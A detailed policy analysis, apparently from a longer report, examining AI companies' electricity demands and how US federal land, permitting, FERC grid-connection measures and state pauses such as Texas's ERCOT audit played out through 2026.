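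The only deadline left from that submission was 2030, the year by which he said China aimed to lead the world in AI. His other reasons were economic. ChatGPT had grown from 400 million to 800 million weekly users since March, and OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), its public summary of the letter, cites this growth as a reason to find more energy urgently. Lehane also cited an internal OpenAI analysis in which the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure adds more than 5 percent to economic growth over three years. He did not include the analysis, so officials could not check it.

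### Testing the comparison with China

The letter's 12 percent figure for the United States is confusing. Lehane wrote that China's 429 gigawatts were more than half of all global electricity growth and that the United States had contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". The 12 percent can't be a share of the world's new capacity, because the world would then have added 425 gigawatts, less than China added alone. It matches 51 divided by 429, and OpenAI described the American figure in its public summary as "roughly one-eighth of China's increase". The American share of world growth in capacity was probably closer to 6 percent.

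A bigger problem is that capacity measures the most a plant can produce, not the energy it does produce. Solar panels and wind turbines have low capacity factors, meaning that their average output over a year is a small share of their maximum. Utility Dive quotes figures from the research group Ember showing that China's wind and solar capacity grew from 635 to 1,408 gigawatts in the three years to 2024. If it grew by the same percentage each year (about 30 percent), China added some 330 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2024, or three quarters of the 429 gigawatts.

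If wind and solar average 20 percent of their capacity and everything else averages 60 percent, China's new plants would produce an average of 66 gigawatts from wind and sun (330 × 0.2) and 59 from the rest (99 × 0.6). These percentages are round assumptions, and real plants vary a good deal. The table compares the Chinese total with two extreme cases for the American 51 gigawatts.

| Capacity added in 2024 | Average output | Energy in a year |
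|---|---|---|
| China, 429 GW | About 125 GW | About 1,100 TWh |
| United States, 51 GW, with China's mix of plants | About 15 GW | About 130 TWh |
| United States, 51 GW, with no wind or solar | About 31 GW | About 270 TWh |

The adjustment cuts China's 429 gigawatts by about 70 percent, but it also cuts the American figure. China still leads by a factor of four to eight, with the factor higher if more of the American total was solar and wind.

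China also uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so the gap is about two- to fourfold relative to the size of each system. Most of China's new power will go to factories, homes and vehicles, as most new American power would if AI were not growing so fast.

OpenAI's best reply is that AI companies need power on top of what everyone else is using, so the relevant measure is how quickly a country can add it. Fifty gigawatts of data centers running at full load would take up 40 percent of the average output that China added in 2024. In the United States they would take up a year and a half of additions, or more than three years' worth if the new plants were mostly solar and wind. China is also installing batteries to carry solar power into the evening. By Ember's count, it installed more of them in 2024 than the United States and the European Union combined. A country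 that builds this fast can supply a sudden new industry without disputes over who gets connected first.

The reply is sound about construction but less convincing about AI, because data centers need chips as well as electricity. American data centers already used almost half of all data-center electricity worldwide, despite China's lead in building power plants. In September, Krishnan and Amodei were still arguing over whether selling American chips to China would help its AI companies catch up, which would hardly matter if power were what held those companies back.

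China's mix of plants also raises the question of what the United States would build to reach 100 gigawatts a year. Gas could supply only part of it. Liam Denning, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist writing in the Taipei Times (2025), cites an analyst's figure that the fastest sustained pace of American gas construction in 15 years was 12.5 gigawatts a year. Twice that would be a quarter of Lehane's target. Latitude Media concludes that renewables would inevitably make up most of the 100 gigawatts, with some gas. Lehane did not say this explicitly to the administration, which had left solar and wind out of its energy emergency, but he did mention that OpenAI was building both gas and solar plants for its own sites.

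### Altman's 250 gigawatts

In September Altman gave OpenAI employees a much larger figure, writing in a Slack message that the company's "audacious long-term goal" was 250 gigawatts of capacity by 2033, up from around 230 megawatts at the start of 2025. The journalist Alex Heath reported the message in his newsletter, and Fortune's *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (2025) describes it.

Denning estimates that 250 gigawatts is about a third of peak demand on the American grid. That comparison assumes every site would be in the United States, but Colvin (2025) reports that Altman had data centers around the world in mind. If half the capacity were in the United States, it would use about a sixth of the peak. Even a quarter of the 250 gigawatts would exceed California's record demand.

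The goal would have OpenAI grow more than a thousandfold in eight or nine years, or 2.2 to 2.4 times a year. The power used by the largest training runs had been growing at almost exactly that rate. Altman's number therefore matches the recent trend extended to 2033 and applied to a whole company, although EPRI expected that such growth would almost certainly slow by the 2030s.

Altman's public plans were smaller but also called for rapid expansion. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan* (2025) reports that on October 28, the day after Lehane's letter, he described plans for 30 gigawatts at a cost of $1.4 trillion, with a long-term aim of adding one gigawatt a week. At that rate, 52 gigawatts a year, a single company would add data-center capacity as fast as the United States added power-plant capacity of every kind in 2024.

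Each gigawatt cost over $40 billion at the time, so 250 would cost more than $10 trillion. Costs had also moved in the wrong direction. In 2024 OpenAI had priced a five-gigawatt campus at $100 billion, or $20 billion per gigawatt. In his October letter Lehane described Stargate as a commitment of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, which is $50 billion each. (He wrote that OpenAI had announced both figures in January, but the January announcement gave only the dollars.)

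Denning considered it infeasible to supply the 250 gigawatts with gas plants. Building at twice the fastest sustained pace of the previous 15 years would yield only 200 gigawatts in eight years, and since turbines do not run at full capacity all the time, a gigawatt of data centers needs more than a gigawatt of turbines. The Information also thought the goal unlikely by 2033, barring a quick success with nuclear fusion or AI servers in space. Denning was more hopeful about data centers adjusting their power use. He cited a Duke University analysis which found that doing so for a handful of hours a year could free up about 100 gigawatts of existing capacity, as much as Lehane wanted the country to build annually.

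The 250-gigawatt figure was an ambition in a message to staff, and Lehane did not present it to the government. But utilities could still read about it in the news. Those that Denning's sources tracked had already reported inquiries from data-center developers totaling 601 gigawatts, though much of that was double-counted or wishful.

### The "backstop"

OpenAI had $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years and annual revenue of about $20 billion, so it had to explain where the money would come from. On November 5 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips for data centers. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she said "Exactly", according to Warren's (2026) letter to Altman. Lenders would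 charge less interest under such a guarantee because the government would repay them if the borrower could not.

The reaction was immediate and hostile. Friar said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day Sacks announced that there would be no federal bailout of AI. Officials told Bloomberg that the idea was not on the table (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

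Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees with the government only for building chip factories in the United States and had not formally applied for any (Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025)).

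The company's requests over the year do not all fit that description.

| Date in 2025 | Speaker or document | Support | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 13 | Lehane's first letter | Tax credits, loans and other vehicles | Companies building AI infrastructure |
| September | *Electrons Are Destiny* | Loan guarantees for buying American-made chips | AI companies |
| October 27 | Lehane's second letter | 35 percent tax credit | Makers of servers and grid equipment, AI data centers |
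| October 27 | Lehane's second letter | Grants, loans, loan guarantees | Manufacturers and suppliers of materials |
| November 5 | Friar | Federal guarantee for chip financing | Companies buying chips for data centers |
| November 6 | Altman | Loan guarantees | Chip factories only |

Altman's statement about guarantees is compatible with the October letter, in which Lehane proposed them for manufacturers, but it is hard to reconcile with the September blueprint, in which OpenAI proposed guarantees so that AI companies could buy chips "at scale", partly to reduce those companies' financing costs. Friar said something very similar two months later, so her answer looks more like existing company policy than a slip. If the government guarantees a factory's loan, taxpayers lose money when the factory fails, whereas if it guarantees an AI company's loan for chips, they lose money when the AI company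 fails.

OpenAI did not withdraw its request for a tax credit. On November 7 Altman defended it as "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to DZRH News' *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025). He argued that reviving American manufacturing of everything from turbines to steel would help other industries as well as his own.

Altman is correct that a tax credit differs from a loan guarantee, but the credit is not clearly better for taxpayers. A guarantee costs the government nothing unless the borrower defaults, while a tax credit costs it money even if the company thrives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives the credit's rate as 35 percent. For a one-gigawatt site costing $50 billion, the credit would be up to $17.5 billion, depending on which costs Congress allowed.

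Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Sacks and Kratsios in a November 18 letter whether they planned any tax credits, guarantees or use of the Defense Production Act for AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks had not replied by late January. Warren then wrote to Altman, noting that he had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but not guarantees for the whole industry, which would also benefit OpenAI.

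She also asked what OpenAI would do if its models stopped improving and the expected demand did not appear. This was a question about the forecast, although neither she nor OpenAI framed it in terms of AGI. Anyone lending against hundreds of billions of dollars in future revenue has to believe the models will get much better or many more people will pay for them. A guarantee would shift the risk that the lender is wrong to the public.

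### Did support for the build-out weaken?

After the GPT-5 launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote a *New York Times* essay calling on the government to rethink policies that rested on "wildly overinflated expectations". He estimated that AGI was 8 to 15 years away. Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length, replied that a model on the existing trend was no reason to rethink anything, and that 8 to 15 years was still very soon.

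The administration continued to support data centers. Trump's July order remained in force, and in October the Energy Department raised the issue of large electricity loads with FERC. In his November post ruling out a bailout, Sacks also said that the government wanted to make permitting and power generation easier (Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*). In December Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI that again made global dominance the goal, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

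The doubts about AGI may have influenced the refusal of a backstop. An official who believed that reaching AGI first would decide the contest with China would find it dangerous to let the leading American developer go bankrupt. Sacks believed that five companies were about equally good, so he could accept losing one. Still, a bailout for a company valued at $500 billion would have been unpopular whatever he thought about AGI.

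Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted instead that officials would feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI. This would have affected safety policy more than power lines. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, suspected that the companies wanted officials to feel less urgency. He told Goldman that Altman had stopped using the term AGI to avoid regulation, and that it was smarter for executives to discuss AGI "in private with their investors".

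Support for the policies may have continued because they never depended on AGI forecasts. Trump wanted more energy production and fewer environmental reviews before any AI company wrote to him, and neither the July plan nor the order gave AGI as a reason. Market share, investment and competition with China may have been enough to justify the policies. If so, OpenAI dropped AGI from its case for power because the case was just as strong without it, and officials could doubt AGI in public because nothing they were building depended on it.

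Another reading is that by the autumn the projects no longer depended on the forecasts. The forecasts had helped make data centers a national priority in 2024 and early 2025, and the projects had since gained supporters of their own. The AI Now Institute gives a version of this argument when it describes a race to AGI that governments treat as having its own momentum. Once a state has a construction site and a promise of jobs, its politicians will defend the project regardless of when AGI is expected.

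Officials' behavior after August fits both readings, so the test can show only a limited amount. The test also came after the main federal order and relies on what Sacks and Krishnan said in public. Neither had based the case for power on an AGI date, so their doubts did not remove a reason they had given. Still, support persisted, which counts against the idea that it depended on officials continuing to expect AGI within a few years.

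The second reading is hard to test because almost any outcome would seem to confirm it. A collapse in support would be taken as evidence that the forecasts mattered, and its survival as evidence that they had mattered earlier. The reading needs evidence from before August, and the best evidence concerns investors more than officials. Goldman writes that the promise of AGI helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars. Some of that money, and the partnerships it made possible, went into the six Stargate sites that Lehane listed in October. Those sites had nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and over $400 billion in planned investment. By then the White House had buildings to support in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin, whatever it believed about AGI.

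## 2026: what federal land, permitting and grid measures delivered

Under Biden's January 2025 schedule, developers were to start building AI data centers on federal land by January 1, 2026, and have them running at full capacity by the end of 2027. Trump's Energy Department adopted nearly the same dates. In December 2026, none of the department's sites had a working data center, and the earliest opening date any developer there had given was 2028.

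### Federal land

The Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and chose four of them in July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It wrote in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* that partners "could be selected by the end of the year". It later turned to a fifth site, a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which now has by far the largest project.

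| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | None apparently announced | Not settled | Choice was due December 19, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | None | Not settled | Department turned down the proposals for now |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for the power (July 2026) | 1.8 GW | Power contract needs state approval, completion in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum (July 2026) | 1 GW | Company chosen to negotiate a lease |
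| Portsmouth | SB Energy (March 2026) | 10 GW | First 0.8 GW due in 2028, the rest by 2032 |

In Idaho, the department wanted projects that could cover their costs without direct government funding. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), applications were due on November 7, 2025, and a decision was due six weeks later. No decision seems to have followed.

At Oak Ridge, the department asked for proposals for two parcels totaling 245 acres and received them by the December 1 deadline. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department was turning them down to concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. A department spokesman gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. If the department could manage only a couple of these leases at a time, its staff capacity limited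 the program, regardless of any changes to environmental reviews.

The Savannah River project is at an earlier stage than its place in the table might suggest. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department handling the project, chose Amentum to build a one-gigawatt data center and about two gigawatts of power plants, gas at first and nuclear later. But NNSA (2026) cautioned that the choice was not a final lease award and that the project still needed permits and other federal approvals.

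Paducah allows the best comparison with Biden's schedule because the department has published both a selection date and a completion date. Biden gave agencies three months to get from inviting proposals to announcing winners. At Paducah this took eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. Biden then allowed two and a half years from the announcement to full operation. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the end of construction, at least four and a half years after the selection. On that schedule, the project will finish more than three years after Biden's target date, and the late selection explains only about 13 months of that delay. Biden's agencies might also have missed his deadlines, since his order never led to a lease.

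Paducah and Portsmouth both have power lines left from when the government enriched uranium there, which took enormous amounts of electricity. Those lines are more useful than the land's exemption from zoning, and the department listed existing transmission capacity first among Paducah's advantages. NextEra still plans two gigawatts of new gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for a 1.8-gigawatt data center, and expects to have power left over for the regional grid.

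### The Portsmouth campus

SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank, announced its ten-gigawatt Portsmouth campus and held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026. In August, OpenAI agreed to lease about eight gigawatts of it for 20 years. That exceeds the capacity of the five-gigawatt campus that OpenAI had described to Biden administration officials two years earlier, which the head of Constellation Energy considered infeasible.

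Some of the campus, perhaps including everything built in the first years, will stand on private land. SB Energy's permit filings describe several data centers and power plants on just over 1,000 acres of private property around the federal site (Forster (2026), *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The federal land has been undergoing a long cleanup of radioactive and other contamination. On the private parcels, SB Energy does not have the exemption from state and local land-use permits that had attracted Anthropic to federal sites. It has applied to Ohio's environmental agency for permission to fill streams and wetlands, and by November it had halved the project area in its application because of concerns about cultural sites (Forster (2026), *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*).

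SB Energy also needs an agreement with Pike County. The county's commissioners approved a nonbinding outline on November 18. Salley (2026) reports in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that the parties had finished the text only that morning. The outline (Pike County, 2026) would give each data center building a 15-year property tax exemption. In return, SB Energy would pay local governments and schools $1.5 billion.

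Only $120 million of this is due if no building operates. The other $1.38 billion assumes 17 buildings, each bringing in about $5.4 million a year for 15 years, and the company owes nothing for buildings it never builds. If demand for AI falls short, the county and its schools will lose most of the promised income, but they won't have to pay off an unused power plant, as ratepayers might.

Eight months after the groundbreaking ceremony, and with six weeks left in 2026, the outline still described construction as expected to begin that year.

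Biden had wanted the Defense Department to invite proposals for military land by March 31, 2025. The Air Force did not do so until October, when it offered about 3,100 acres on five bases from California to New Jersey. Less than three months earlier, Trump's order had left the defense secretary to decide whether leasing was desirable at all.

### Permitting

It is too early to measure how much time Trump's permitting order of July 2025 has saved. At the 2024 median of 2.2 years, an environmental impact statement begun in the week of the order would be finished in about October 2027. Most of the statements agencies finished in 2026 were begun while Biden was president. Agencies can save time sooner by using a categorical exclusion or a shorter assessment, but measuring that saving requires an estimate of how long the full review would have taken.

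One request did produce a quick but small result. Anthropic had asked for a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers, and Trump had told the Army to consider it. When the Army Corps of Engineers renewed its nationwide permits in January 2026, it added data centers to the examples of commercial development that an existing permit covers. That permit lets a project fill no more than half an acre of wetland or stream, a tight limit for a 1,000-acre campus.

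In its announcement about Paducah, the Energy Department mentions only one outstanding approval, a state decision by the Kentucky Public Service Commission on the contract to supply the campus with electricity. This also suggests that federal reviews were not the main worry there.

The main permitting bill of 2025 was the SPEED Act, sponsored by Representatives Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat. It would have narrowed the effects that agencies must study under NEPA and cut the deadline for suing over a permit to 150 days, from six years in many cases. The House passed it in December 2025 by 221 votes to 196. Days later the administration halted construction of five offshore wind farms, and the leading Senate Democrats in the permitting talks withdrew. They saw little point in a law to speed up permits if the president could still cancel projects that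 already had them.

The permitting law that Trump signed on December 3, 2026 shares the SPEED Act's aims but also expands federal authority over large transmission lines, which the SPEED Act did not. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for more federal authority over such lines, but Trump's plan and order of July 2025 left it out. Wind and solar developers also wanted this change and had complained for years about state vetoes of power lines. Because large lines take so long to build, any that benefit from the law are unlikely to carry power before the 2030s.

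### The request to FERC

Power plants join the transmission grid under procedures that FERC has approved, while large customers follow rules that vary by utility and state. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to set national rules that would make the connection of large loads "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory", a phrase that Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026) quotes. The rules would apply to customers of more than 20 megawatts, who would pay for all the grid upgrades they needed. Those willing to cut their use when power was short would get faster connection studies. Wright wanted a final decision by April 30, 2026. The secretary can propose rules to FERC and set a deadline, but the commissioners decide what to do with the proposal.

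The request started an argument about jurisdiction under the Federal Power Act, which gives FERC authority over transmission and wholesale power and leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states. A data center is a retail customer, but it may also connect directly to an interstate transmission line. Wright argued that FERC had authority over the connection because it was part of transmission, and that states would keep authority over the sale of the electricity.

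State regulators feared that connecting a data center could not be neatly separated from supplying its power. If FERC requires a utility to connect a one-gigawatt data center, the state commission has to make sure that the utility has a gigawatt to sell, decide who pays for any new plant, and explain the result to the utility's other customers. A state that controls the connection can also refuse it or demand better terms first. In favor of federal authority, FERC has set the terms for connecting power plants since 2003, and a data center of that size affects the transmission network in several states as much as a power plant does. The comments on Wright's proposal ran to more than 3,500 pages, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

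### What FERC did in June

On June 18, 2026, seven weeks after Wright's deadline, FERC chose a slower and legally safer course. It issued a "show cause" order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois; MISO and SPP in the middle of the country; and the operators for California, New York and New England. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load* reports that the vote was unanimous.

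FERC used Section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it replace an operator's tariff (its approved rules and charges) after finding it unjust or unreasonable. The first step is a show cause order, which requires the operator to defend its existing rules for large loads or propose better ones. The operator has 60 days to answer, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The orders did not themselves change any tariff or tell the operators which rules to adopt, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

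This was much less than Wright had requested. A national rule would have covered utilities that belong to no regional operator, including most of those in the Southeast, where data centers are also multiplying. The six orders do not cover them. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, describe FERC as stopping short of the administration's wishes while keeping the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators did not find their own. He called this "a statement of duty" and denied that it was a threat, according to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

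The administration treated the orders as a success. In the Department of Energy's statement (2026), Wright credited Trump with an era of growing electricity demand "driven by manufacturing, innovation, and economic growth", and his deputy, James Danly, called the orders an important step. Neither mentioned AGI or referred to AI by name. Both mentioned Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the administration's promise that new data centers will not pass their costs on to existing customers. By the summer of 2026, officials were including that promise in nearly every data-center announcement, including those for Paducah and Savannah River.

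### PJM's rejected plan and the November filings

PJM matters most of the six because its region includes northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centers in the world, and Ohio, where OpenAI will rent the Portsmouth campus. Developers were asking to connect data centers faster than anyone was building power plants to serve them, a problem PJM was already trying to solve and that faster connections would make worse. PJM proposed that large new customers could connect without bringing matching new generation, but that it could then cut their power when supplies ran short.

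FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan on October 9, 2026, including the interim service and the "bring your own new capacity" rules. FERC's reasons were that the curtailment scheme intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

The first reason directly affects Wright's request. A year after he asked FERC to take charge of connecting large loads, the commissioners found that a grid operator they regulate had gone too far into state territory. The two positions can be reconciled, since connecting a data center to a transmission line is arguably transmission, while deciding which retail customers lose power in a shortage looks much more like a state matter. But a connection rule that cannot settle who gets cut off leaves out the question that utilities and ratepayers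 care about most. It also makes it harder for companies to offer flexibility in exchange for a faster connection, as OpenAI had proposed.

The grid operators sent FERC their new proposals in mid-November, five months after the June orders. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) presents PJM's proposal as the most ambitious. It would study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. Separate processes now handle the two, so a data center and the gas plant meant to supply it can get their answers years apart. Other operators focused on flexible loads, customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

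In *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, the investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026) reports that all six grid operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, and expects them to drive out speculative requests by making it expensive to hold a place in line. This would help ratepayers and serious developers. Utilities had been counting the same project several times because its developer applied in several places, and a false request can lead a utility to plan a power line. The proposals can take effect after 60 days unless FERC rejects or suspends them, so no large customer could have benefited by December 2026. After October, nobody could assume that FERC would approve them all.

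FERC's progress on connecting power plants was more concrete. In November it approved a MISO plan to speed up studies of projects already in line, about 125 gigawatts of generation and storage that would otherwise have faced delays (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). But in June the trade group Advanced Energy United had praised grid operators' reforms while finding no evidence yet that they were processing requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*). The shorter waits for plants that opened in early 2026 do not contradict this, because the median wait was 4.8 years and most of those plants had therefore applied around 2021, well before any of the 2025 measures.

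### Emergency orders for old power plants

The quickest tool was Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the emergency authority that Anthropic had suggested as a last resort for connecting AI sites. Wright had been using it since May 2025 to stop old power plants from closing.

The first plant kept open was J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant of about 1.4 gigawatts. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025. Eight days before that, Wright ordered the company to keep it available, citing a risk of shortages in MISO's region that summer. Each order could last only 90 days, so he had to keep issuing new ones. He did the same for gas and oil units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania, and in December 2025 for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. On June 18, 2026, the same day as FERC's orders to the grid operators, the Energy Department announced that it was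 keeping the Indiana plants open again to protect reliability and hold down electricity costs.

As early as April 2025, in an order telling Wright to make more use of Section 202(c), Trump attributed the surge in electricity demand partly to AI data centers and partly to manufacturing. This argument depends only on demand that is already rising.

The claim about costs is harder to accept. Consumers Energy put the cost of running Campbell from May 23 to the end of September 2025 at $80 million after income from electricity sales, or a little over $600,000 a day. FERC let the company recover the money from customers across the northern and central parts of MISO's region, most of whom live outside Michigan. The $80 million figure leaves out some benefits. An extra 1.4 gigawatts lowers market prices on the hottest days and could prevent a blackout, which would cost far more than $80 million.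 But the owner and the state's regulators had planned for the closure and arranged replacement capacity, so the orders mostly duplicated protection that was already in place.

The orders kept capacity on the grid within days, which neither the land program nor the permitting order could do, but they did not assign any of that capacity to AI.

### Where the delay was

Portsmouth's schedule is the most useful evidence about what was holding up the largest sites. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, 8 percent of the campus, in 2028 because the existing grid can supply most of the power. The rest depends on more than nine gigawatts of gas plants costing $33 billion and over $4 billion of transmission lines, with construction running until 2032. Since the first phase is limited to roughly what the grid can already deliver, the schedule suggests that the main obstacle was power supply rather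 than permits for data centers.

Nine gigawatts of gas generation equals almost nine months of construction for the whole country at the fastest sustained pace of the previous 15 years. Turbines and transformers were also scarce, so the longest delay for a site of several gigawatts was in building new power plants and connecting them to the grid. Equipment and interconnection were the two largest parts of that delay. State approvals came next and varied widely from place to place. Federal environmental review was a burden for some projects, but nothing in the published schedules for Paducah and Portsmouth suggests that it determined either site's opening date.

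The government most fully adopted the companies' requests that addressed the smallest delays. It granted the exclusions from NEPA and offered the land, but it did little about the equipment shortage. Both companies had correctly identified slow grid connections as a key problem and asked for faster ones. FERC was working on this, but 20 months after Anthropic's first letter, no large customer had connected under a new federal rule.

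Permits may matter more than these schedules suggest. Manufacturers want a deposit before they reserve a turbine, and lenders may not fund the deposit until the site has its approvals, so a year's delay in permitting can delay the turbine by a year. Reform would most help projects that have not yet ordered equipment, which would open in the 2030s. That is a sound reason to pass a permitting law, but it would not get power plants built in time for the powerful AI that some people expected in 2027.

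Some developers are avoiding the wait for grid interconnection by relying on dedicated power plants. In November 2026, Ohio regulators approved two gas plants that will serve only data center campuses in central Ohio (Zuckerman 2026, *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*). Such plants still need turbines and state approval.

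## 2026: state pauses, and forecasts turned against the build-out

While Ohio was approving private gas plants for data centers, other states were trying to slow construction. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, paused environmental permits for the largest data centers. Three weeks later, in August 2026, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, stopped the largest data centers from connecting to the main Texas grid. Abbott had called his state the "epicenter" of AI development in 2025, when he was courting giant projects.

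Voters were complaining about electricity bills, water use and new power lines across rural land. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that Abbott had lost support over data centers and the lines. He was running for reelection, and a Fox News poll in late July put him one point ahead of his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa. By March, more than 100 communities around the country had enacted moratoriums and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The law firm Linklaters counted more than 300 data-center bills by the summer.

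These complaints do not depend on when AGI arrives. Someone who thinks AI is a passing fad has just as much reason to oppose a power line, and more reason to worry about who will pay for it once the fad ends.

### The Texas pause

In his first order, on June 10, Abbott told the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure needed to serve them, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). The two bodies had until July 17 to report what they had done and where they needed new laws. Their measures included making data centers contribute toward lower residential bills and stopping large ones from diverting existing power supplies from the grid.

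Officials had less success finding out how much water the sites used. Only 17 percent of data centers answered a mandatory survey from the Texas Water Development Board, although ignoring it can be a misdemeanor. The utility commission's voluntary survey had a response rate below 30 percent.

On August 3 Abbott ordered an audit of every data center advancing through ERCOT's connection process and said that none could proceed until it was complete. Developers have to disclose:

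- Tax breaks and other public money they receive or expect.
- Projected electricity use and any power plants on the site.
- Projected water use, where the water will come from and how they will cool the computers.
- Steps to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors.
- Who owns and controls the project.

The letter set no deadline. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) told clients that the letter was "not a moratorium on data center development", while Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) called it a moratorium on new connections. Both descriptions are accurate, since developers could keep building data centers but could not connect them to the grid. FERC has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid lies within Texas, so Abbott could hold up connections there while FERC was pressing other grid operators to speed them up.

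That day, ERCOT paused a grid study called Batch Zero and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more final approval to draw power, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026).

Batch Zero was itself an attempt to speed up connections. ERCOT used to study each large customer separately, until more than 1,800 requests overwhelmed the process, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). ERCOT is now studying the first 250 to 300 eligible projects together. They would add about 200 gigawatts of demand, more than twice the grid's record peak. The whole queue totals 474 gigawatts, much of it speculative or duplicated. Developers want a place in this batch because it could take most of the power available until 2032, and later projects may wait years for new lines.

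The pause did not apply to factories and other large customers, or to data centers under 75 megawatts, which local utilities could still connect. It also exempted approved sites under construction, sites that supply their own power, and parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). But ERCOT held back 17 large projects, mostly data centers, that had passed all of its studies and were waiting for permission to switch on. They would draw 6.6 gigawatts after a buildup of about five years.

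The exemption for self-powered sites gives developers another reason to build their own gas plants. It may also let them avoid the questions about water, because ERCOT is collecting the answers through the utilities that connect each site.

### How the audit works and where it stands

ERCOT divided the audit into two reviews. In one, it checks whether each project in Batch Zero is as far along as its developer says. Depending on how a project qualified, the developer may have to show control of the land, financial security, a confirmed customer, orders for equipment with long lead times and binding construction contracts. ERCOT can inspect sites where developers want power before April 2027. A project loses its place if it fails the checks or its developer does not respond.

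The other review covers the governor's questions about water, public money and neighbors. It applies to more than 400 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 megawatts or more, according to *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026). Under ERCOT's August plan, the only penalty for projects that did not answer this review was being named in a confidential version of ERCOT's report. That was a weak way to get answers to residents' questions, since so many data centers had already ignored a mandatory water survey. Regulators could still be stricter, because Abbott's letter threatened to deny connection to projects that broke the rules.

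ERCOT planned to file both reports on December 10, 2026, a week before the utility commission's December meeting. On that timetable, the pause was still in force in early December. The Batch Zero study will miss its deadline of April 9, 2027, and ERCOT had not set a new one by late August. The state legislature, which meets in January, could delay the study further. Abbott said in August that he would work with lawmakers to require efficient cooling and reports on water and electricity use, and to repeal some tax exemptions.

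The audit probably changed the timing of projects more than their prospects. ERCOT had already planned spot checks of the same projects and moved those checks ahead of the study. The utility commission let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Many developers were not ready anyway, since only about 18 percent of the 290 technical models that ERCOT had reviewed were acceptable the first time.

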